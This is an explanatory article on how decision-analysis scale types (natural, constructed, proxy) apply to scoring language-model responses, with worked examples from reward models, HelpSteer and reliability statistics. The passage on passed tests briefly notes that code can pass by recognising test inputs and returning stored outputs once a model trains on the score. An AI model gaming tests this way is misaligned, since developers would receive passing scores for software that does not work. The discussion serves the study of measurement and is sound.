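# Natural, constructed and proxy attribute scales for rating model outputs

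## The three kinds of attribute scale, and how responses are scored

Decision analysis helps people choose between options when they have several goals and cannot fully achieve them all. For example, they may want a power plant that is cheap to run, safe for its neighbours and harmless to the local salmon. An attribute scale measures how far an option achieves one of these goals. Analysts sort attribute scales into three kinds. A natural scale is already in general use and measures the goal directly, as dollars measure cost. A constructed scale is made for the purpose, with its levels described in words or examples. A proxy scale measures something related to the goal, in the hope that the two are correlated.

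The classification also applies to the scores that people and programs give to language models' responses. Developers use these scores to compare models, to pick the best of several responses, and to train models to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones. Because training pushes a model toward whatever earns a high score, it matters a good deal whether "4 out of 5 for helpfulness" measures helpfulness.

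### Objectives and their scales

An objective is something that someone cares about in a decision. A power company may want low costs, and a person who asks a chatbot a question may want a response that is accurate or useful for their purpose. In the standard definition, from Ralph Keeney's *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), an attribute is a measurement scale that indicates how far an option achieves the corresponding objective. One of his examples is profit in 1975 in thousands of dollars, on which an option might score 188. With one scale for each objective, every option is described by a list of numbers.

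Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory at length in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005), Keeney and Gregory still complained that analysts typically give too little thought to the choice of scale, and offered a procedure for choosing among natural, constructed and proxy scales.

*Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions* (Franco and Montibeller, 2010) describes a case that used all three kinds of scale. A client had to choose a site for an industrial plant in Brazil. One objective was low logistic cost, which the client measured in US dollars, a natural scale. Another was a supply of skilled labour, which has no ready-made unit, so the analysts constructed a scale from labels. These ran from a region where similar plants had already produced plenty of skilled workers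 down to a site where the company would have to train every new employee. The client also wanted a site that would get planning permission, and for this the analysts used the number of months the authorities would need to process the application. This is a proxy scale, because the processing time does not determine whether permission is granted.

Constructed scales can be much more detailed than a few labels. Keeney and Nair (1976), in *Evaluating Potential Nuclear Power Plant Sites in the Pacific Northwest*, compared nine candidate sites for a public power agency in Washington State. Two ecologists on the team built a scale from 0 to 8 to rate the biological damage that a plant would do at each site. Level 0 is the complete loss of a square mile of land that is already all farmed or built over, with no loss of native communities. Level 4 is the loss of a square mile that is half farmed or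 otherwise disturbed and half native second growth, along with 15 percent of the wetlands or endangered-species habitat. Level 8 is the loss of a square mile of virgin forest, or of the local wetlands or endangered-species habitat. These descriptions are called anchors. An expert who visits a site can compare it with the anchors and judge which two it falls between, and another expert can check the judgement.

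The same study also uses a proxy scale, which is easy to miss because it looks so exact. To measure the danger of radiation to people nearby, Keeney and Nair used an index from the US Atomic Energy Commission, the site population factor. It adds up the people who live within 50 miles, gives more weight to those closer to the plant, and divides the result by what a uniform density of 1,000 people per square mile would give. A factor of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a uniform density of 100 people per square mile. Keeney and Nair called this an "objective scale", since every point on it has a definite numerical meaning. They distinguished it from the ecologists' "subjective index" for biological damage, which is less exact but describes the damage itself. In the three-way classification, though, the population factor is a proxy, because it counts people within reach of the hazard and leaves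 out how likely a release of radiation is and how many people would fall ill from one.

### One measure, several objectives

Whether a scale is natural or a proxy depends on the objective it is paired with. An example from Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) shows this, although he used it to separate means from ends. To address carbon monoxide, the US Environmental Protection Agency could try to reduce emissions of the gas, its concentration in the air, people's exposure to it, or the harm to their health. Each of the first three matters mainly because of the next.

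Tons emitted per year is a natural scale for the objective of reducing emissions, and a very good one. For reducing concentrations it is a proxy, because the same ton disperses quickly on a windy plain and lingers in a narrow street. It is a weaker proxy for exposure, since nobody is exposed to a high concentration where no one is present. It is weaker still for health, because a dose that barely affects a healthy adult can be dangerous to someone with heart disease. The scale becomes less suitable because the objective changes, not because the readings become less accurate.

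Keeney pointed out that the agency can protect health in ways other than cutting emissions. If it tracks its success only in tons of emissions, it gives no credit to steps such as moving people away from the gas or warning the most vulnerable to stay indoors, however many people they save. A proxy can thus miss improvements in the objective that come by another route, as well as give credit when the objective has not improved.

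In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) define a proxy as an indirect measure of an ultimate objective, and their experiments suggest that people tend to give proxies too much weight. Franco and Montibeller advise using a direct measure wherever one exists, and otherwise splitting the objective into parts that can be measured directly, without splitting it too far. They also prefer a natural scale to a constructed one when a natural scale is available and gives decision-makers a clear way to assess the options.

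### Natural scales and value judgements

Even a natural scale involves a value judgment. Keeney's example is the objective of minimising loss of life, which can be measured in deaths or in years of life lost. Both scales count something real. If we count deaths, preventing the death of a ten-year-old is worth the same as preventing that of an eighty-year-old. If we count years, preventing the child's death is worth eleven times as much, because in Keeney's figures the child stands to lose 66 years and the older person 6.

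Suppose an agency can pay for only one of two programmes. The first would save one ten-year-old, and the second would save ten people aged eighty. Counted in deaths prevented, the second programme is ten times better. Counted in years of life saved, it is slightly worse, at 60 against 66. No further fact about the programmes will settle which count is right. Whoever picks the scale decides what is bad about a death, perhaps without noticing.

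Keeney and Nair had a milder form of the problem with salmon. The number of fish killed is a natural scale, but they found it insufficient because each stream has its own line of fish, so losing 2,000 from a stream of 2,000 is a bigger loss than from a stream of 50,000. They recorded both the size of the stream's population and the percentage lost. For the Columbia River, which has more than 350,000 fish from many streams, they used the simple count.

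### Five properties of a good scale

Keeney and Gregory list five properties that a scale should have, whichever kind it belongs to. In Franco and Montibeller's account they come to roughly this:

- Unambiguous: there is a clear relation between what an option would bring about and the level that describes it.
- Comprehensive: the levels cover the full range of consequences that the options could have.
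- Direct: the levels describe the consequences that matter, as directly as possible.
- Operational: people can get the information that the scale calls for in practice, and can make trade-offs between objectives with it.
- Understandable: the people deciding can grasp what the levels and the trade-offs mean, and can explain them to others.

These properties can conflict. Proxy scales are indirect by definition, and analysts accept them mostly because they are operational. For example, an analyst can look up how many months a planning office takes, but not what it will decide. Constructed scales can be as direct as their makers like, but their usual weakness is ambiguity, because two readers can interpret words such as "wide availability" differently. Franco and Montibeller note that quantitative scales tend to be less ambiguous than qualitative ones. They also want the top and bottom of every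 scale to be well specified, because badly chosen limits distort later trade-offs.

### How responses get their scores

Most scores for language-model responses come from a Likert scale, a rubric or an automated judge. A Likert score is a rating on a short ordered set of levels, usually five. A rater reads the response and gives it, say, a 4 for helpfulness. (People who work on language models use the term more broadly than survey researchers do.) A rubric is a list of requirements, called criteria, written for a particular task. Each criterion carries points, and the response's score is the total. For example, a response to a medical question might earn 5 points for telling the person to seek urgent care and 2 for asking about other medicines. An automated judge is a language model that rates another model's response. The term refers only to the rater, which can use either a Likert scale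 or a rubric.

Developers usually care about more than one objective, and a training method usually needs a single number. The common solution is an additive reward, a weighted sum of the scores on the separate scales:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the response's score on the first scale, w₁ is the weight the developer gives that scale, and so on. Suppose the scales are accuracy, usefulness and brevity, each from 1 to 5, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A response with scores of 4, 5 and 2 gets 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 3.9. Another, with scores of 5, 3 and 3, gets 2.5 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 4.0 and ranks higher. If the developer changes the first two weights to 0.4 each, the totals become 4.0 and 3.8, and the first response ranks higher.

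The weights set how many points on one scale are worth one point on another. With the original weights, one point of accuracy is worth one and two-thirds points of usefulness. *Value-Focused Thinking* argues that it is meaningless to call saving lives five times as important as saving money until someone names the amounts, but that it makes sense to say saving five million dollars is as desirable as preventing one casualty. "Accuracy matters most" is similarly incomplete until it is clear what a point on each scale stands for.

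The additive reward resembles the additive utility function that decision analysts have used for decades. In Keeney's 1975 survey, that function is also a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1, and it represents someone's preferences only if those preferences meet certain independence conditions. However, Keeney's sum uses the utility of each score rather than the raw score. An analyst obtains this utility, a number between 0 and 1, by asking the decision maker how much each level is worth. A developer who adds up raw Likert scores skips that step and in effect assumes that moving from 1 to 2 is worth as much as moving from 4 to 5.

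### Order and distance

That assumption may be false, because the scale may be ordinal rather than interval. An ordinal scale gives only order, so a 4 is better than a 3, but not necessarily by as much as a 3 is better than a 2. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps also mean equal differences. Dollars and tons meet this standard, at least as measures of cost and weight.

Constructed scales usually come with no such guarantee. Game (2013) illustrates this in *Steps to Better Metrology* with a tool that conservation planners use to rate habitats. The tool turns verbal ratings into numbers, with Very Good as 4, Good as 3.5, Fair as 2.5 and Poor as 1, and averages three of them for each habitat. A habitat with three ratings of Fair has a total of 7.5. One with two ratings of Good and one of Poor has a total of 8, so it ranks higher. But the word "Good" doesn't have to mean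 3.5. If the designers had picked 3, which keeps the ratings in the same order, the second habitat would have had a total of 7 and ranked below the first, even with the same verbal ratings.

Game suggests testing whether a scale supports arithmetic by asking if everyone would agree that a 4 is twice as good as a 2. This test is stricter than necessary for averages on a single scale, which only require equal steps. Average temperatures make sense, for example, even though 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Whether the steps of a five-level helpfulness scale are equal depends on how raters use the levels, and printing the numbers at even distances on a form doesn't make the steps equal.

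### Validity and reliability

Validity and reliability describe how well a scale works in use. Validity is how well the scale measures its intended objective. Reliability is how free its scores are from error, so that the same response would get the same score again. *A protocol for the development and piloting of quality measures*, written for a diabetes-prevention programme in the British health service, requires a valid measure to accurately capture the quality of care and a reliable one to produce similar results under different conditions, including when different people apply it.

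Reliability has an exact definition, which comes from the theory of educational and psychological tests. The theory starts from a simple model:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that a response would get if raters of the same sort scored it over and over. The error is whatever pushes one particular rating above or below that average, such as a tired rater or a hasty reading. If the errors average out to zero and have no connection with the true scores, then the variance of the observed scores (their spread around the mean, in squared units) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores:

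reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Reliability ranges from 0, when all the variation in ratings is error, to 1, when ratings contain no error. If the true scores of a batch of responses have a variance of 0.4 and the errors have a variance of 0.6, the reliability is 0.4, and 60% of the variance in the ratings is noise.

Reliability depends on the scale, the raters and the batch of responses. If the same raters score a batch of more similar responses, with a true variance of 0.2, reliability drops to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, even though the raters are just as careful as before. Reliability measured on responses of very mixed quality is therefore a poor guide to how well the same raters will distinguish between several good ones.

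The standard remedy for noise is to average several raters. If their errors are independent and equally large, the mean of k ratings has only 1/k of the error variance, while the true variance stays where it was. Writing r for the reliability of a single rater, this leads to the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the mean of k raters = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For r = 0.4, three raters give 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67, and six give 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. The first two extra raters add 0.27 and the next three add only 0.13, so the returns diminish quickly. The formula depends heavily on the errors being independent. Five copies of one automated judge, or five people who have learned the same shortcut, will agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the response, and averaging them helps less than the formula predicts.

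Averaging ratings does not make them more valid. The "true" score in the model is only the average that the raters would settle on, and that average may reflect something other than the attribute being rated. If every rater gives longer responses an extra half point for usefulness, whether or not the length helps the person who asked, that half point is part of the true score, and adding more raters will not remove it. The carbon monoxide gauge is the extreme case. Its readings of tons emitted may be almost free of error, but taking more of them does not bring the agency closer to knowing how many people the gas has made ill.

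## Which qualities of a response can be measured directly

Several qualities of a response are easy to measure directly, such as its word count, the time it takes to arrive and the output of its code when run. These measurements may not capture what the developer cares about, so each scale is worth checking before it gets a weight in an additive reward.

### Four questions for classifying a scale

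Four questions are usually enough to classify a scale and find its weak spot:

1. What is the objective?
2. Does the scale measure the objective itself, or something upstream of it, such as a cause or an early sign?
3. Would two people read off the same number?
4. What could raise the number without serving the objective?

*Value-Focused Thinking* recommends asking why an objective matters. If it matters only because it leads to something else, it is a means, and what it leads to is a better candidate for the objective. A developer may want short responses because users are busy, in which case the real objective is to save reading time. The questioning should stop before the objective becomes too broad for the decision. Keeney's example is a person deciding what to have for dinner. Dinner affects their quality of life, but quality of life is too broad an objective for that choice because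 most of what they can do about it has nothing to do with dinner. For a response, a reasonable place to stop is whatever the user came for, such as a working script or a letter to the landlord.

A proxy scale measures something upstream of the objective, while natural and constructed scales measure the objective itself. According to Game, two people using a natural scale should be able to measure the same thing and get the same number. If someone first has to tell them what a 3 means, the scale is constructed.

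Franco and Montibeller classify scales by how directly they measure the objective and, separately, by whether their units already exist. A proxy can therefore have ready-made units, like the months a planning office takes, or levels that someone had to define.

The last question is a check on the earlier answers. If it is easy to think of a way to raise the number without advancing the objective, the scale is probably a proxy, even if it didn't look like one at first.

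### The qualities sorted by kind of scale

The table applies these questions to the qualities people most often want in a response. Helpfulness appears twice because it has two very different candidate scales.

| Quality | Objective behind it | Candidate scale | Kind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Brevity | Number of words | Natural | Leaves out whether the words were needed |
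| Cost | Low spending | Dollars per response | Natural | Leaves out the cost of repairing a bad response |
| Delay | A short wait for the user | Seconds until the response is complete | Natural | Varies with the load on the servers |
| Correct final answer | The right result | Match with a known answer, 0 or 1 | Natural | Software can misread the answer; lucky guesses count |
| Working code | Software that does its job | Share of tests passed | Proxy, in ready-made units | Covers only the cases that someone tested |
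| Format | Obedience to explicit instructions | Share of instructions met, checked by a program | Natural | A useless response can score full marks |
| Factual accuracy | True statements | Share of claims with support | Constructed | Depends on what counts as a claim and as support |
| Helpfulness, by outcome | The user gets the task done | Tasks completed, or minutes saved | Natural | Slow, expensive and noisy |
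| Helpfulness, by rating | The user gets the task done | Rating from 1 to 5 | Constructed | Raters judge before anyone knows the outcome |
| Coherence | A reader can follow the text | Rating against anchors | Constructed | Raters draw the line between levels differently |
| Tone | Manner that suits the reader | Rating against anchors | Constructed | Readers want different things |
| Harmfulness | Nobody comes to harm | Rating of the text's content | Proxy, with constructed levels | Leaves out what people do with the text |

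Most of the natural scales here measure the form of a response or the resources it uses. Some of the other classifications are debatable. Coherence, for example, could be measured on something close to a natural scale by giving readers a short quiz on the text and counting the correct answers. This takes far more work than asking for a rating, so developers use ratings instead, as in HelpSteer2, a public dataset where coherence is one of five rated attributes. Tone is harder to measure because a chatty reply may please one person and irritate another. Two raters are unlikely to agree on the right tone until they are told what kind of reader to have in mind.

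Harmfulness is a proxy because any harm comes after the response and often falls on someone the rater doesn't know. The number of injuries would be a natural scale, but developers don't want to wait for injuries to happen, so raters score the text instead. The same instructions for mixing chemicals may do no damage or a great deal, depending on who uses them.

### Length

Word count is a natural scale for brevity because it measures it directly. Two people will get the same number, apart from small differences in how they count hyphenated words.

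Word count is a proxy for thoroughness. The objective is to cover everything the reader needs, and length is at best a sign of that, since covering more usually takes more words. Suppose someone asks which documents they need to renew a passport, and the correct list has four items. One response names all four in 60 words. Another names only three in 200 words, most of them about planning ahead. Measured by word count, the second response is more than three times as thorough, even though it leaves out a document the reader needs.

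Even word count, a direct measure of brevity, is a proxy if the developer wants brevity because it saves reading time. It is a fairly good proxy, but a hundred words of a tenancy agreement take longer to read than a hundred words of small talk.

Length also affects scores that aren't explicitly about length. Many developers use a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between responses and gives each new response a single number. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that these models tend to favour longer and more detailed responses and to overlook factual errors.

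### Formats and final answers

Whether a response follows a format instruction, such as "use at most 100 words" or "answer without the letter u", is about the easiest thing to check. A few lines of code can do it with the same result every time. But this check cannot establish whether the response is otherwise any good, since a string of random consonants would also satisfy the rule about the letter u.

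*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test for reward models. It has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. The methods the team used to establish which responses were correct give a fair idea of how directly one can measure each quality. For format, they added an instruction to each prompt and used small programs to find one response that followed it and three that didn't. They then checked by hand that following the instruction hadn't made the response worse in other ways.

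Correctness in mathematics is harder to measure than it looks, even though an answer is either right or wrong. To sort the responses, Malik and colleagues began with majority voting, which treats the most common final answer as correct. This is a proxy, because it measures agreement, and several models can make the same mistake. They then verified every item by hand, because software that extracts the final answer from a response is unreliable and may not recognise that "one half", "0.5" and "2/4" are the same answer. Matching also fails when a question has several good answers. One of their prompts asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a scale that accepts only "red" would mark six correct colours as wrong.

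Safety could not be checked by running a program or looking up an answer. The researchers wrote rubrics for different sorts of request, had a language model judge the responses against them, and checked every example themselves. They also tried to be cautious where users might disagree about what a model should do. This caution makes the scale more reliable but narrows the objective to what people agree on.

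Reward models were weakest on format, the quality that is simplest to check. The best performer in the paper's main results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the right response in 96.7% of the safety items and 66.3% of the format items, where guessing would get 25%. Two-thirds of the leading models scored below 50% on format. Some of the gap may be due to harder items, since a response that breaks one formatting rule can look almost identical to one that keeps it, although a short program would have found the difference.

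### Passed tests

Developers often score code by running it against a set of tests. Each test supplies an input and compares the program's output with the expected one. If the attribute being rated is passing these tests, the number passed is a natural scale. Two people who run the same tests on the same code will normally get the same count.

The number of tests passed is a proxy for the objective, which is software that works. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the median of a list, and all ten tests use lists of odd length. A function that returns the middle element of the sorted list passes all ten but gives a wrong answer for most lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle elements.

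More tests help, but they cannot cover every input. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, so a million tests cover almost none of them. Testing is still useful because programs tend to fail on predictable inputs, such as empty lists and negative numbers, and a well-chosen suite concentrates on those.

A correct program will also fail a test that requires specific error-message wording the user never specified. And a program can pass without solving the problem if it recognises the test inputs and returns stored outputs. Such false passes matter much more once a model trains on the score.

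A mathematical proof that the code meets its specification would cover every input. It would still be a proxy for whether the software does its job, because the specification may be incomplete.

### Supported claims

One common way to measure factual accuracy is to break a response into separate claims, check each against a source, and report the percentage that are supported. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, works this way. The percentage depends on what someone decided to count as one claim, so it is not a purely natural scale, although it looks like one.

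The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" contains one error, since one of her two prizes was in chemistry. One checker might count two claims, one about her birth and one about her prizes, and score the sentence 50%. Another might count four: that she was born in Warsaw, that she was born in 1867, that she won two Nobel Prizes, and that both were in physics. Three of those are true, so the score would be 75%. Neither checker has made a mistake, and the scores differ only because they divided the sentence into claims differently.

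"Support" also needs a definition. If the checker may use only one encyclopedia article, and that article leaves out where Curie was born, a true claim about her birthplace has no support. The designers must decide whether to count the claim as an error, drop it or check another source.

So the scale is a count in constructed units. It is still usable, because written rules for splitting sentences and choosing sources can help two checkers reach similar scores. But a score of 75% under one set of rules is not comparable with 75% under another.

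The share of supported claims is also easy to raise. If a model adds six safe statements about Curie, such as that she was a scientist and lived in France, the four-claim version of the sentence goes from three out of four to nine out of ten, but the error remains. A response that makes only one obvious claim scores 100%. That score is reasonable if the objective is to say only true things, but if the objective is to inform the reader, the share of supported claims is a proxy and would need to be paired with a scale for what the response leaves out.

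Checking every claim in a response takes a lot of work, so people who need many scores look for shortcuts. Malik and colleagues asked two language models, independently, whether each response as a whole was accurate, and assigned a label only when the two agreed. This takes less work, but it probably removes many of the difficult cases, because judges are likely to disagree on those.

### Which kind to choose

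Franco and Montibeller report Keeney and Gregory's advice to choose direct scales over proxies, even if the analyst has to split the objective to get them, and natural scales over constructed ones. Direct scales come first because they only require a judgement about how much the objective matters, while a proxy also requires a judgement about how it relates to the objective. For example, to decide what one more passed test is worth, a developer needs some idea of how much each test adds to the chance that the software works, which varies between test suites. Natural scales are preferred to constructed ones because nobody has to write and test the anchors, and people already understand units such as seconds and dollars.

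A constructed scale for the right objective is preferable to a natural scale for the wrong one. This is easy to forget because the natural scale takes less work to use and looks more scientific. For thoroughness, a rating with good anchors ("covers every step the user must take", "omits one step that the user could work out") is better than a word count, although it needs a careful reader.

Practice doesn't always follow this order. According to *Six Common Mistakes in Conservation Priority Setting*, planners commonly turn to expert judgement and constructed scales when they lack direct data and have no simple surrogate they find satisfactory, so they consider proxies before constructed scales. This is understandable, because a surrogate that is already in a database doesn't have to be collected. Developers of language models are similarly tempted to use anything they can compute automatically.

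Splitting an objective into parts can count the same concern twice, so Franco and Montibeller want a set of objectives to be concise and free of redundancy. Suppose a developer splits helpfulness into "correctness", "accuracy" and "ease of use", with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A single factual error that lowers both the correctness and accuracy scores by one point lowers the reward by 0.6, although the developer may have intended a reduction of 0.3. Splitting also usually leaves part of the objective unmeasured. Scales for correctness, format and length miss most of what people mean by a helpful response.

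### A natural scale for helpfulness

If helpfulness means that users get done what they came to do, natural scales for it include whether they completed the task and how many minutes they saved. Later outcomes also provide natural scales, such as a student's exam mark or whether a boiler still worked in the spring.

Time saved is the difference between how long a task took with the model's help and how long it would have taken without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person on the same task, so researchers randomly assign tasks to be done with or without help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers predicted that the tools would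 cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools. After finishing, the developers still believed that the tools had made them 20% faster.

The developers used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to what current models do. The gap between the measured times and the developers' impressions is more relevant here. The developers were experts judging their own work just after doing it, and a rater who scores someone else's response for helpfulness without trying to use it has less evidence than they did.

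Training seldom uses such outcomes, mainly because it needs so many scores. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues scored eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, or 160,000 in total. If each response had needed only ten minutes of a user's time, the scoring would have taken about 27,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. Many outcomes also arrive too late, and most users never report them.

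A user's later result is also hard to attribute to particular responses. *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program* describes an ideal attribute as one that responds directly to the possible actions and is not sensitive to other things that vary a lot or lie outside the manager's control. An exam mark falls short of this ideal because it depends on the student's ability and how they slept, and perhaps on fifty responses from the model over a month, of which three were useful. Training requires identifying those three. It also often requires comparing several responses to the same prompt, and a user who has finished the task with one of them can't start afresh with the next.

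Game advises that when data on the natural scale are missing, experts should estimate on that scale rather than switch to a constructed one. As a possible compromise, raters could estimate how many minutes a response would save its user instead of scoring it from 1 to 5. The developers' mistaken impressions suggest that such estimates would often be wrong, but someone could measure the error by timing a sample of users, and there is no similar way to check a helpfulness score of 4.

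### Adding checks to a learned score

Where direct checks exist, a developer can combine them with a reward model that covers the rest. Peng and colleagues built a system of this kind called RewardAgent. Its score is an additive reward:

reward = λ × preference score + w₁ × factuality score + w₂ × format score

The preference score comes from an existing reward model, ArmoRM. For each prompt, a language model first decides which of the two checks are relevant, and the system uses only those.

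For the format check, a language model lists the instructions in the prompt that a program could test, such as a word limit, and writes a short Python script for each. If a script crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. Each script returns 1 if the response follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The format score is the average of these results, so a response that follows three out of four instructions gets 0.75.

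Peng and colleagues' factuality check looks only for factual differences between two responses, gathers evidence on those, and gives each response a 0 or a 1. They considered checking every claim, in the style of FActScore, but judged that it needed too many web searches. Checking only the differences saves a lot of work, but it makes each score depend partly on the other response in the pair. If both contain the same false date, the check will miss it.

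On pairs of responses where one was known to be better, ArmoRM alone chose the better response 56.5% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks, not far above the 50% expected by chance. RewardAgent running on GPT-4o mini reached 72.5%. The improvement was larger when the worse response broke a single instruction, with accuracy rising from 59.5% to 78.0%. Some of those instructions concerned style or content, which the scripts cannot test, so a perfect score was unlikely.

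To test whether the gains came simply from adding a second model's score, Peng and colleagues replaced each check with a plain score from the same language model. Replacing the format check lowered accuracy on the instruction-following pairs from 75.5% to 60.4%, and replacing the factuality check lowered accuracy on one of the factual benchmarks from 73.1% to 54.0%. So the step-by-step procedure accounts for most of the improvement.

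The paper calls both checks "verifiable correctness signals", but they are of different kinds. The format check counts the instructions met, using scripts that anyone can rerun. The factuality check relies on a language model's judgement and, by default, on evidence from the model's own memory. When the system used Google search results as evidence, its overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 70.3%, possibly because the results contained irrelevant material.

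Peng and colleagues also used the scores for training, with a version of RewardAgent that ran on smaller open models. They took the highest- and lowest-scoring of the eight responses to each prompt and trained Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to prefer the higher one. Training on ArmoRM's choices lowered the model's score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 54.8% to 51.6%, although its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, rose from 5.2 to 6.0. Training on RewardAgent's choices instead raised the two scores to 55.3% and 6.1. On IFEval, which tests format instructions, the model rose from 43.3% to 52.7% with ArmoRM and to 58.2% with RewardAgent. The checks thus improved the qualities they measured with no apparent loss in general conversation.

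All three weights in the formula were 1.0, so following every format instruction added exactly as much to the total as one unit of ArmoRM's preference score. That unit has no meaning outside ArmoRM, so the equal weights aren't neutral. Peng and colleagues note that other weights may suit other uses, and leave adapting the weights to each prompt for future work. The system has no separate check for tone, coherence or most aspects of helpfulness, so these affect the total only through ArmoRM's estimate of what people would prefer.

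## Likert scores as constructed scales

Helpfulness, coherence and tone have no quick direct check, so developers usually ask people to read a response and pick a level. The best-documented example is NVIDIA's two datasets of such scores, HelpSteer (2023) and HelpSteer2 (2024). NVIDIA also published the raters' instructions, so anyone can look up what a 3 was supposed to mean. The company has since moved to other ways of collecting feedback, but researchers still use the scores and the five attributes they measure.

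### How NVIDIA built the scales

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) created *HelpSteer* to provide data on what makes a response helpful, because models trained only on people's preferences can learn shortcuts such as writing longer responses. About 200 raters in the United States, hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, scored 37,120 responses on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each attribute had five levels, numbered 0 to 4. The raters first took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. One rater then scored each response, independently of the other responses to the same prompt.

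The instructions gave raters a brief description of each attribute and anchors that described each level. The description of helpfulness was little more than an instruction to judge how useful and helpful the response is overall. A response at level 4 is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", while one at level 3 is "mainly aligned with what the user was looking for" but could still be better. Raters can learn from the brief description which way the scale runs, but they need the anchors to distinguish a 3 from a 4.

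*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept these anchors almost word for word but changed how the raters worked. At least three people now scored each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Each response had 3.41 raters on average, so if every response had either three or five, about a fifth had five. Each rater also scored two responses to the same prompt, one after the other. In total, about 1,000 raters scored 21,362 responses.

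### The anchors and the five properties

Keeney and Gregory's five properties are a useful test of the helpfulness and correctness scales. Both scales are easy to understand because their anchors use everyday words. They are fairly operational, since a rater can produce a score without special equipment or a long wait. Correctness is harder to rate because someone has to check the facts. Wang and colleagues left out prompts containing code because their raters were not programmers, and they let raters mark themselves as unsure when they couldn't verify a key claim.

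An operational scale should also help people make trade-offs, and the anchors are less useful for this. A developer who reads "mostly helpful" and "extremely helpful" has little idea how much correctness is worth giving up to move from the first to the second.

The helpfulness scale is direct in its wording, although raters have to predict usefulness from the text. It is not fully comprehensive, because its lowest level is "not useful or helpful at all". A response that leaves the user worse off than no response, such as by sending them to the wrong office, gets the same 0 as one that only wastes their time. HelpSteer2 has a separate pass-or-fail rating for safety, but that mainly covers things like hate speech and illegal activity.

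The main weakness is ambiguity. Most of the helpfulness anchors differ only in the adverb before "helpful", so they give limited guidance to a rater who is unsure what counts as helpful. The ecologists who rated power-plant sites had more concrete anchors, which described a square mile of a particular kind of land.

Worked examples in the HelpSteer2 guidelines fill some of this gap, but they also show how different two responses at the same level can be. In one example, the user asks a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence that says the same thing gets 3. In another, the user asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema, and a list of twenty suggestions that breaks off in the middle of a word also gets 3. Most users would mind the cut-off list more than the full sentence. A second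 response to the eczema prompt gets 1, the level for responses that are still usable in a small way, although it tells the user that their body and soul may be tainted and that they need spiritual guidance.

Correctness has a different problem, because it combines two objectives. The HelpSteer2 guidelines call it "Correctness/Completeness", and most of its anchors mention both. A response at level 1 is "mostly wrong or incomplete", so it can get a 1 because most of it is false, or because it is true but leaves out most of what the user asked for. In an example from the first HelpSteer guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response just copies the passage's first sentence. The response contains no error, but it gets a 1 for correctness because it is incomplete.

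By combining the objectives, whoever wrote the anchors also set a single trade-off between them for every prompt in the dataset. A response at level 3 can be missing a little information but cannot contain anything misleading. A complete response with one minor invented detail therefore belongs at level 2, below an accurate response with a minor gap. That may be the right ranking for medical advice, but a user who wants a list of gift ideas might prefer the complete response.

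Splitting the correctness scale would avoid this. The HelpSteer2 raters already recorded much of the information needed, because they also had tick boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information and missing key information. Those ticks are more useful to a developer than a correctness score of 1, since a model that invents facts needs different training from one that stops too soon.

### Measuring agreement with weighted kappa

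If anchors are ambiguous, two raters will often choose different levels for the same response. Counting exact matches is a crude way to measure this, because it treats a 3 against a 4 as being just as bad as a 0 against a 4. It also gives credit for matches that would happen by luck. Wang and colleagues used quadratic-weighted kappa, which deals with both problems:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

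The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same response. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference when every score from the first rater is paired with every score from the second, regardless of which responses they belong to. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when the observed disagreement equals the disagreement expected by chance.

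Suppose two raters score four responses:

| Response | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Second rater | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The squared differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and average 0.5. Across all 16 possible pairings the average is 5, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/5, or 0.9. If the second rater had given response D a 4, the observed disagreement would be 4.5 and the chance disagreement 4. That single large disagreement would lower kappa to about −0.13, slightly worse than chance.

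Kappa also depends on how varied the responses are. Suppose the first rater gives scores of 4, 4, 4 and 3, and the second gives 4, 4, 3 and 4. They differ by one point on two responses, as in the table, so the observed disagreement is again 0.5. But chance disagreement is now only 0.375, because nearly every score is a 4, and kappa is −0.33. Reliability also falls when the responses become more alike. When kappa is calculated with squared differences, it is usually close to the reliability of a single rater's scores.

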